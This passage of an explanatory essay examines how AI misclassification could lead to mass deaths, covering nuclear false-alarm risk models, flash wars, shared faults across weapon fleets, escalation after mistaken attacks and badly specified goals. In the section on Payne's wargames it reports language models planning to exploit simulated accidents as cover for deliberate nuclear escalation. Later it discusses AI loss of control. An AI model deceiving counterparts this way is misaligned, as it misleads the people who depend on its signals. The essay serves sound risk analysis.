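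So s and ℓ rise together in a crisis, and multiplying their peacetime averages understates the danger. Barrett and colleagues take the safer approach of calculating the risk separately for calm periods and crises, then adding the two.

### An estimate, and what it depends on

Barrett and colleagues did not have exact values for these factors, so they gave each one a range and ran their model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The model estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches nuclear missiles in response to a mistaken warning.

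| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first case, the chance of at least one such launch in 50 years would be about 36% at the median, 1% at the bottom of the range and 97% at the top.

The model assumes that the American alarm rates of 1977 to 1983 still apply, and apply to Russia too. It sets the annual chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% most likely, and the length of each crisis between 13 and 30 days. It also includes nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this contributes far less than ordinary false alarms.

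The weakest part is ℓ, the chance that leaders launch once a false alarm has reached them. For calm periods, the researchers had one case, in 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. They treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on that case, which gives an average of one in three. For crises, they had no cases, so they used an average of one in two. These are standard ways to express ignorance, not evidence that leaders are so willing to launch. If the true chance in calm periods were 1%, the risk from those periods would be about 30 times lower.

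The researchers accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, and that their model omits many ways in which things could go wrong, which would make its results too low. They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. The historical record doesn't narrow the range much. The 37 years they consider passed without an inadvertent war, which only rules out a yearly risk above about 8% with 95% confidence. The estimate covers only one pair of nuclear-armed states.

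The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals, because the same doubtful inputs are used for each policy. Two measures would lower the median risk from 0.9% without requiring better software. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall to 0.3%. If both countries took their forces off alert half the time, without either being able to detect when the other had done so, it would fall to about 0.5%.

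### What AI could change

AI could reduce the risk by helping officers clear up false alarms faster. Within seconds, a program could compare a warning with the raw data from every satellite and radar, recognise data formatted like a training exercise, or match a rocket's track to an announced launch. If this halved the average time to clear up a false alarm to 1.75 minutes, the share still unresolved at the decision deadline of about three minutes would drop from 40% to 16%. AI might also detect signs of a real attack that tired officers overlook, but false alarms matter more because there are so few real attacks to detect.

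Such a program would be difficult to train because developers have no real nuclear attack to learn from and must simulate one, although they can collect plenty of harmless events, including test launches, space launches and sunlit clouds. A classifier trained on simulated attacks would be most confident that it had detected an attack when the input looked like a simulation, so it might well have confidently classified the 1979 training tape as a Soviet attack.

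Warning systems are also hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a system produces a serious false alarm less than once a century, its operators would need to run it for about 300 years without one. They could test it on recorded and simulated data instead, but those tests would miss any conditions that nobody had thought to include, and such conditions caused most of the errors from 1979 to 1995.

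A learned model might also make errors harder to dismiss. The chip produced absurd numbers that changed from one screen to the next, which helped convince officers that something was broken. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks what would have happened if the screen had instead shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. A call to NORAD might not have settled whether the warning was real if NORAD's staff did not understand how the program had reached its conclusion. Automation bias would make the problem worse, particularly if the program explained its warning in fluent prose.

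Combining the sensors' data in one model could also undo the benefit of having several sensors. Satellites and radars make mostly unrelated mistakes, but a single program that interprets data from both could misinterpret both at once. Displaying each sensor's raw reports separately would still let operators check one sensor against another, if they had time to read them.

Whether faster advice makes leaders safer depends on what happens to the time it saves. If analysis takes three minutes less, a president could have three more minutes to wait for radar data. But planners could instead shorten the schedule, leaving the president with the same few minutes and fewer officers having looked at the data.

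The same reconstruction argues that the technology may matter less than the procedures and assumptions around it. If officers expect a Soviet attack at any moment, they will write checklists that favour a rapid response, whatever technology produces the warnings. This argument fits the record of June 1980 well but is less convincing as a general claim about AI, because a more realistic false warning would probably have fooled more of the people who recognised the chip's errors.

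### Who controls a launch

Governments reveal little about AI in nuclear command. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the command wanted AI to help people make decisions faster but must never let it make those decisions. Russia is widely reported to have kept Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Most accounts describe it as a set of sensors and written rules with a duty crew in a bunker. No nuclear-armed state has acknowledged giving a machine-learning model the authority to launch weapons, but none has published a full account of the software in its warning system.

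A computer can influence leaders without controlling weapons or classifying missiles. In the early 1980s, the KGB fed thousands of economic, political and military indicators into a model that scored Soviet strength against American strength, which was fixed at 100. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, Soviet officials considered 60 the lowest safe score, and by 1984 the model rated their country at 45. A falling score like this could have made leaders more inclined to believe a false warning.

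Public commitments to human control mostly concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement from China's leader. A month later, the United States put into law a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of command systems that use AI. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

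These promises usefully rule out a machine that launches by itself. But people were in control during all four false alarms, and the promises do not prevent a president from deciding to launch because of a false warning. Of the statements above, only the 2022 promise clearly covers the information that leaders receive, and it does not specify how to check that information. A more useful commitment would require agreement between at least two warning systems with no shared software or sensors before a leader hears that an attack is under way.

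### Flash crashes and flash wars

Automated systems could also start a crisis by responding to one another. Writers on military AI call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" in American markets on 6 May 2010. A fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

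The fund's program in effect used high trading volume as a proxy for the availability of buyers, which was misleading because machines were passing the same contracts back and forth. The market could collapse without any of the programs malfunctioning.

Automated military escalation might start with two countries' drones patrolling the same border. Suppose each side's software classifies a movement as hostile and responds with 1.5 times the force it estimates the other side used. After ten responses, the force would have grown 58-fold. With a factor of 0.8, it would have shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. The fighting grows whenever the factor is above 1, regardless of speed, but faster responses leave people less time to intervene.

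Clashes between drones differ from automated trading in several ways, some of them reassuring. Drones have to travel to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition, whereas a program can trade the same contract thousands of times. Governments can refuse to automate their responses, and no known system would escalate a drone clash to a nuclear launch without human orders. A large automated clash is therefore more likely to contribute to nuclear war by creating a crisis, in which leaders trust false warnings more, than by triggering a launch automatically.

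A flash war would be worse in other ways. On the day of the crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No comparable authority can halt two hostile armies at once, and deaths can't be reversed as trades can. There is no confirmed case of a flash war, so the market crash shows how such a feedback loop works but can't be used to estimate how likely one is between armies.

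### Language models that misread an opponent

Simulated crises provide some evidence about how well AI systems judge an adversary's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

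Payne placed the possible actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, though the models received only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers. Comparing the models' predictions with what the opponent did shows how much they misread the opponent.

| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
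| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Overestimated by 6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Underestimated by 43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Overestimated by 55 | 8% |

The averages are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. All the conventional military options lie between 40 and 100, so an error of 60 points could mean confusing an exercise with a general war. Near the top, a single step is 100 points. The last column is more worrying because an army cannot prepare for an escalation that its adviser failed to predict.

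Some of the worst errors came from relying on an opponent's past behaviour after its situation had changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive when it was about to lose at a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive after GPT-5.2 had held back for most of 18 turns. GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which a random accident in the simulation then turned into all-out nuclear war. Some accounts, including a few of Payne's footnotes, say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his main text makes clear that it did not. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, yet it predicted only another threat.

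The models also assumed that opponents thought as they did. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement and did not consider that it might be deliberate. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues had earlier found a related weakness in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, where models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

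One of Payne's scenarios resembled a false warning. The briefing stated that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Gemini interpreted three turns of nuclear warnings as cover for final preparations and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth. In a different game with the same briefing, Claude noted that its intelligence about the opponent was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent, and began by pulling its forces back. The instructions practically told Gemini to strike first, which partly explains its choice, and two games are far too few to establish how either model usually responds.

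The accidents are the closest parallel to an early-warning error. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The simulation disclosed each accident only to the model whose action it had changed, so the escalation looked deliberate to the opponent. The model could have publicly said that the escalation was accidental, but some models planned to exploit the confusion instead. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a nuclear deployment it was about to make on purpose.

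Payne did not run the same games with human players, so the results can't show whether people would have misread their opponents less. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a model may behave differently in a game than when advising a real government. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic concern is that officials learn to trust a model as an adviser because its predictions are usually good, and it then misclassifies a desperate opponent as a bluffing one.

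## How plausible is a large-scale catastrophe

Misclassification could kill a million people in three main ways. Individual errors could add up over time, a shared fault could make many machines err on the same day, or a single error could provoke people into a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar list, but with a single act that has huge direct effects instead of slow accumulation.

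### Errors that pile up

If a system attacks whatever it takes for a threat, the number of people it kills by mistake is roughly

deaths = N × f × r × d

where N is the number of harmless people or objects it examines, f is the false-positive rate, r is the share of false alarms that human review lets through, and d is the average number of deaths per wrongful attack. The table shows how large N must be for a million deaths if each wrongful attack kills one person.

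| False-positive rate | False alarms that pass review | Harmless people examined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.1 billion |
| 1% | 50% | 200 million |
| 5% | 90% | 22 million |

The scenario in the first row would require more people than there are on Earth. In the last row, a government would have to screen a population the size of Sri Lanka's with a bad classifier, barely check the results, and kill nearly one in twenty inhabitants.

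Bombing would not kill a million people by mistake much faster. The 13,500 American strikes in Iran would have done so only if every strike had hit the wrong target and killed 74 people. If 5% of strikes hit misidentified targets and each of those killed ten people, a million deaths would take two million strikes, or five and a half years at the pace of that campaign's first day.

A harmful automated system can keep running long after its errors are known, as Robodebt did for more than two years after newspapers reported its flaw. The people who noticed the error couldn't stop the scheme because those with the authority to do so expected it to save money. The total harm therefore depends partly on how long it takes, after the first error, for someone with authority to agree to stop the system. A system that wrongly killed ten people a day would take 274 years to kill a million, while one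 that killed 1,000 a day would take less than three.

A state that tolerates 1,000 wrongful deaths a day for three years either can't find out whether the dead were threats or doesn't care. If it doesn't care, the killing is misuse rather than error.

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 involved no computers, but it is the nearest historical case of a state that couldn't, or wouldn't, find out that its records were wrong. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In effect, officials classed villages with nothing to spare as having a surplus, and trying to correct the record was dangerous.

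An automated system for handing out food or medical care could fail in a similar way, because hunger and untreated illness kill slowly, without a single event that draws attention. Suppose such a system serves 100 million people and wrongly drops 5% of them, and one in 100 of those people dies as a result. That is 50,000 deaths, which would be a terrible scandal but well short of a million. Reaching a million would take a death rate of one in five among the people dropped, and in a country with newspapers and elections, somebody would probably force a change first. Slow deaths like these could therefore plausibly add up to a catastrophe mainly where people are punished for reporting bad news.

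### A thousand weapons with one fault

Suppose an army fields 1,000 autonomous weapons, each with a 1% chance per day of attacking something it shouldn't. In one case, the weapons err independently. In the other, they all run the same model, and on 1% of days some condition, such as an unusual haze, makes the model fail in every weapon at once.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
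| Expected wrongful attacks per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 30 | Less than 1 in a million | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

The expected number of errors is the same because expected values add up whether or not the errors are related. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about losses in general, and add that dependence can still change the chance of several severe losses at once. The army with the shared fault has many more days without errors, but it also has a disastrous day about three or four times a year.

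Real weapons would fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two weapons, the standard deviation of the daily total is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a 1% chance of error, the standard deviation of the daily number of errors is about 3 when the errors are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of errors raises it to about 32. Even weak correlation therefore makes days with very many errors much more likely.

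The equality in the first row also depends on the assumption that every wrongful attack does the same harm, however many others happen that day. A neighbouring country might accept an apology for ten wrongful attacks but go to war over 1,000, in which case the shared fault does far more expected harm. But an army that had just hit 1,000 wrong targets would surely withdraw the weapon. If it did so after the first bad day, the shared fault would cause about 970 wrongful attacks in an average year, while the independent errors, which are never numerous enough on one day to cause alarm, would cause 3,650. The shared fault can therefore kill fewer people overall and still be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

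In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do if it were faulty, before a person could correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long the correction takes. HARM, an American homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has picked. A Harpy searches on its own for over two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one wrong target. A hypothetical radar-hunting drone that carries several missiles and stays up for a day could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Scharre argues that an army should add up the damage potential of all the weapons that share the same software, because a flaw in one is probably present in the others.

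Scharre gives the example of the F-22, an American fighter jet. On the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the jets suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line, because of a fault that testers had not found. Scharre argues that copies of an automated system can all fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of people across a battlefield will almost never make the same mistake in the same way.

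Replacing people with software makes errors more uniform, but people's errors were never fully independent. Tired soldiers misread a screen independently of one another, but people who follow the same rule tend to make the same errors. The Army trained all its Patriot crews to trust the system, and in the Netherlands many different officials and judges applied one reading of the law that ruined thousands of families.

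An army could restore some of that independence by using several models. If it divided its 1,000 weapons among ten models that fail independently, the expected number of wrongful attacks would still be ten a day. At least one group of 100 weapons would fail on nearly 10% of days, but the chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day would drop to 1 in 10²⁰. But separately written programs tend to share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote software to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Models trained on the same public images probably share mistakes at least as often.

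AI agents that share a base model or the same tools may also fail together, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report, which covers the period before December 2025, found little evidence of this in systems in use. Anthropic's 2026 incidents fit this idea, but the Claude models involved had also received the same false statement about internet access.

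An error shared by many conventional weapons would be unlikely to directly kill a million people. If every drone carried four missiles and each missile killed ten people, 25,000 drones would have to fire all their missiles at crowded places before anyone recalled them to kill that many. Countries can build drones in such numbers. Ukraine made about two million in 2024, although most were small and steered by people. For now, a fault across a whole fleet is more likely to cause thousands of deaths than millions, unless someone retaliates.

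### When somebody answers an error

A single mistake could lead to catastrophe through escalation, because people's responses to it would cause the other deaths. Scharre describes how this might begin. Nobody sends a Harpy drone on patrol, because it can't return and launching it is already an attack. But a government might well send an autonomous drone that can return to base to watch a disputed area during a crisis. If that drone then destroys a rival's radar, it may have classified the radar correctly but wrongly treated a tense peace as a war.

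The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect such errors to spread. He argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are complex enough to surprise their operators and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. By "normal" he meant that they will happen given enough time, even if they are rare. Scharre illustrates coupling with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which a leaking seal led to a string of faults and automatic responses within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Nobody died despite these delays.

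In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside worry that if armies automate retaliation, an accident could become a war before people have worked out what happened. A "flash war" between rival drones would be the extreme case.

An enemy also has reason to distrust the explanation. Scharre points out that during the false alarm of 1983, Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles. But the United States would have denied it even if it had launched them, so a denial would have given them very little reassurance. Likewise, a government that blames its software for sinking a ship may be telling the truth, but a government that sank the ship deliberately could say the same thing.

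History gives more support to the view that mistaken attacks do not lead to war. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that commanders had taken for a spy plane, killing 269 people. The US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2014, a Russian-made missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its crew took the airliner for a military aircraft. In 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a cruise missile. None of these attacks started a war between the countries concerned. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq less than three weeks after the Vincennes incident, and some historians think the shootdown helped persuade it.

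Five cases can't rule out much, though. If each such error had a 45% chance of leading to war, there would still be a one in 20 chance that none of the five did. The errors also affect each other, because a mistake that starts no war can still leave both sides readier to believe the next false warning. The Korean airliner was shot down 25 days before the Soviet satellites mistook sunlight for missiles, and it was one reason relations were so bad that night. The Iranian crew fired in 2020 while expecting American retaliation for Iran's missile attack hours earlier.

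### Why accidents might stay small

Many military analysts think these risks are exaggerated. CNA's 2018 report *AI and Autonomy in War* concluded that the dangers people commonly fear from military AI pose little real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire. It argued that critics picture a weapon acting alone, whereas armies use weapons as part of a larger process with many steps before and after the machine's. RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion about escalation in the article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

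The sceptics have three good arguments: people notice errors, ammunition runs out, and soldiers don't want weapons they can't rely on. Commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby within days of the Tornado shootdown. A drone carries a fixed number of missiles, and someone has to load more. Scharre himself warns that faulty autonomous weapons could attack the army that owns them, which gives commanders a strong reason not to use them.

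Parts of CNA's argument look weaker now. The larger process also existed at Minab, and the strike still went ahead. CNA also treated general AI as "many decades away" if it was possible at all, a claim few people would make so confidently now. Soldiers accept unreliable equipment when they think they need it, as they did with Patriot's faulty IFF. An army that believes its enemy's drones react in seconds will be under pressure to accept a fast weapon with a known flaw.

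The three arguments still rule out most of the danger from accumulation, which depends on nobody acting for years. They also limit the harm from common-mode errors, because a faulty fleet can't fire more than it carries. They apply much less to escalation. After drones hit the wrong ship, a commander can ground them within an hour and the software company can send out a corrected model by evening, but the other side still decides how to respond. Escalation is therefore the most plausible of the three routes, particularly between nuclear-armed states, where the number of deaths wouldn't depend on the number of drones built.

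### Capable systems with the wrong goal

A third view is that progress will fix misclassification. A model that almost never mistakes a school for a barracks will kill fewer people by mistake. On this view, the remaining danger comes from a system that understands its surroundings very well and pursues a harmful goal.

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues looked for such a scenario involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change.

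The researchers judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI system fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. They found a pathogen a more plausible cause of extinction, but one that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and to kill the survivors the AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They also judged that a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could get people to produce them without the world noticing.

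Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". The AI would need an objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. A misclassification would not give a system any of these. For example, mistaking a crowd for an army would not give it a reason to spend years hunting down the remaining survivors.

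This is good evidence against extinction by misclassification, but a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. The researchers deliberately excluded outcomes such as a nuclear war that leaves survivors, which Vermeer calls "cataclysmic". A false warning could start such a war without any of the four requirements being met, because a leader who believed the warning would order the attack. Vermeer also thinks that people could unintentionally build an AI with all four abilities, so the accident might be the creation of the system rather than a later misclassification by it.

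*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the study's reassuring conclusion. One commenter on the post argues that killing everybody becomes much easier once an AI has control over people, because it could order some of them to kill others and would have no need to hurry. That argument is about loss of control, though, and doesn't refute the study's point about accidents.

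The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes the two dangers. It treats agents' mistakes as a reliability problem, which is worse for agents than for chatbots because an agent may do harm before anyone can intervene. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require a system that was able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability harmfully, and was deployed in a setting that gave it the chance. The report judges that the systems of 2025 lacked the ability, and notes that experts disagree widely about the future. It covers general-purpose AI, which excludes systems such as a Patriot battery or an old target database.

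Making systems more capable may not solve the problem of misclassification. Scharre argues that a more sophisticated system can handle more situations, but its operators are less able to predict where it will fail. People learn within a week to be careful with a program that errs once in 100 uses. If it erred only once in a million, they might trust it enough to give it control over things that nobody would have handed to the less reliable version.

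### A wrong idea of a person

A classification error is hard to distinguish from a wrong goal when the faulty class is part of the goal. Suppose an AI system runs a city's electricity supply during a heatwave, with the instruction never to cut the power where this would harm people. It cuts off a district where 50,000 unregistered migrants live, and many of them die of heat. This could have happened in several ways.

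The system might have learned to recognise inhabited buildings from a register of residents, and so classed the district as empty. This is misclassification, because the system would have left the power on if it had classed the buildings correctly.

The system might instead have correctly classified the district as inhabited but been trained to minimise complaints, which the residents never made. More accurate classification would not have saved anyone, because the fault was in the system's goal.

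A system that learned what "harm" means from hospital admissions is hard to categorize. Its data show that migrants live in the district, and it predicts that many of them will die at home, but it classes the outcome as "no harm" because they won't reach a hospital. This is a false negative by the designers' standard, though not by the one the system learned. Correcting the system's definition of harm would save the migrants, so the case passes the test for harm through misclassification. But the correction would also change what the system is trying to do, so the error is both a wrong class and a wrong goal.

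The first and last versions respond differently to correction. If engineers tell the first version that the buildings are full of people, it restores the power. Telling the last version changes nothing, because it already had that information. Better cameras and a second sensor would therefore help only in the first case. In the last, people would have to find the bad definition of harm and retrain the system, or have never given it the ability to cut off a district. A wrong definition of harm is also inherently a common-mode error, because it affects every decision that the system and its copies make.

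Some cases have no agreed correct label. People disagree about whether an embryo is a person and whether losing a job counts as a harm, so a system's answer may be one that some of its designers share. Calling that answer a classification error assumes a position on the moral question.

Sienicki and Sienicki approach the same question through optimisation. They argue that a system can cause catastrophe without malice, by succeeding at a badly specified task. They also give a seemingly reassuring bound on the harm from scoring errors. If the system's score for every available plan is within ε of that plan's true value, the plan it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. For example, if plans have values from 0 to 100 and the scores are never off by more than 3, the loss is at most 6.

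The result holds only if the error is small for every available plan, including strange ones that nobody tested. In the heatwave, hospital admissions may track harm closely for every ordinary plan but fail completely for a plan that leaves people to die at home. A more capable system makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but it can also search through more plans, which makes it more likely to find one whose harm it measures wrongly. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution. The top scorer out of 100 plans is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the top scorer out of a million by about 4.9. A new model that halves the typical error but searches a million plans instead of 100 will therefore overrate its choice by about as much as the old one did.

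### The missing probability

Scharre, the International AI Safety Report, and Sienicki and Sienicki discuss how AI accidents could become severe, but none gives a probability that misclassification will cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction, and argue that every step from the first failure to the final outcome needs its own evidence.

Existing figures don't measure the chance that misclassification causes a catastrophe. Vermeer mentions forecasters who often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but that range covers every cause, including deliberate ones, and excludes disasters with survivors. Barrett and colleagues estimate only the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, and their estimate predates modern AI.

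A rough calculation shows why any estimate of the overall risk that misclassification leads to a large war would be hard to defend. Suppose that automated weapons wrongly attack the forces of a nuclear-armed rival once every five years. If one such attack in 1,000 leads to a large war, the risk is 0.02% a year, or about 1% over 50 years. If one in ten does, the risk is 2% a year, or about 64% over 50 years. The five mistaken attacks since 1983 are compatible with either rate of escalation, and nobody knows whether one attack every five years is roughly right.
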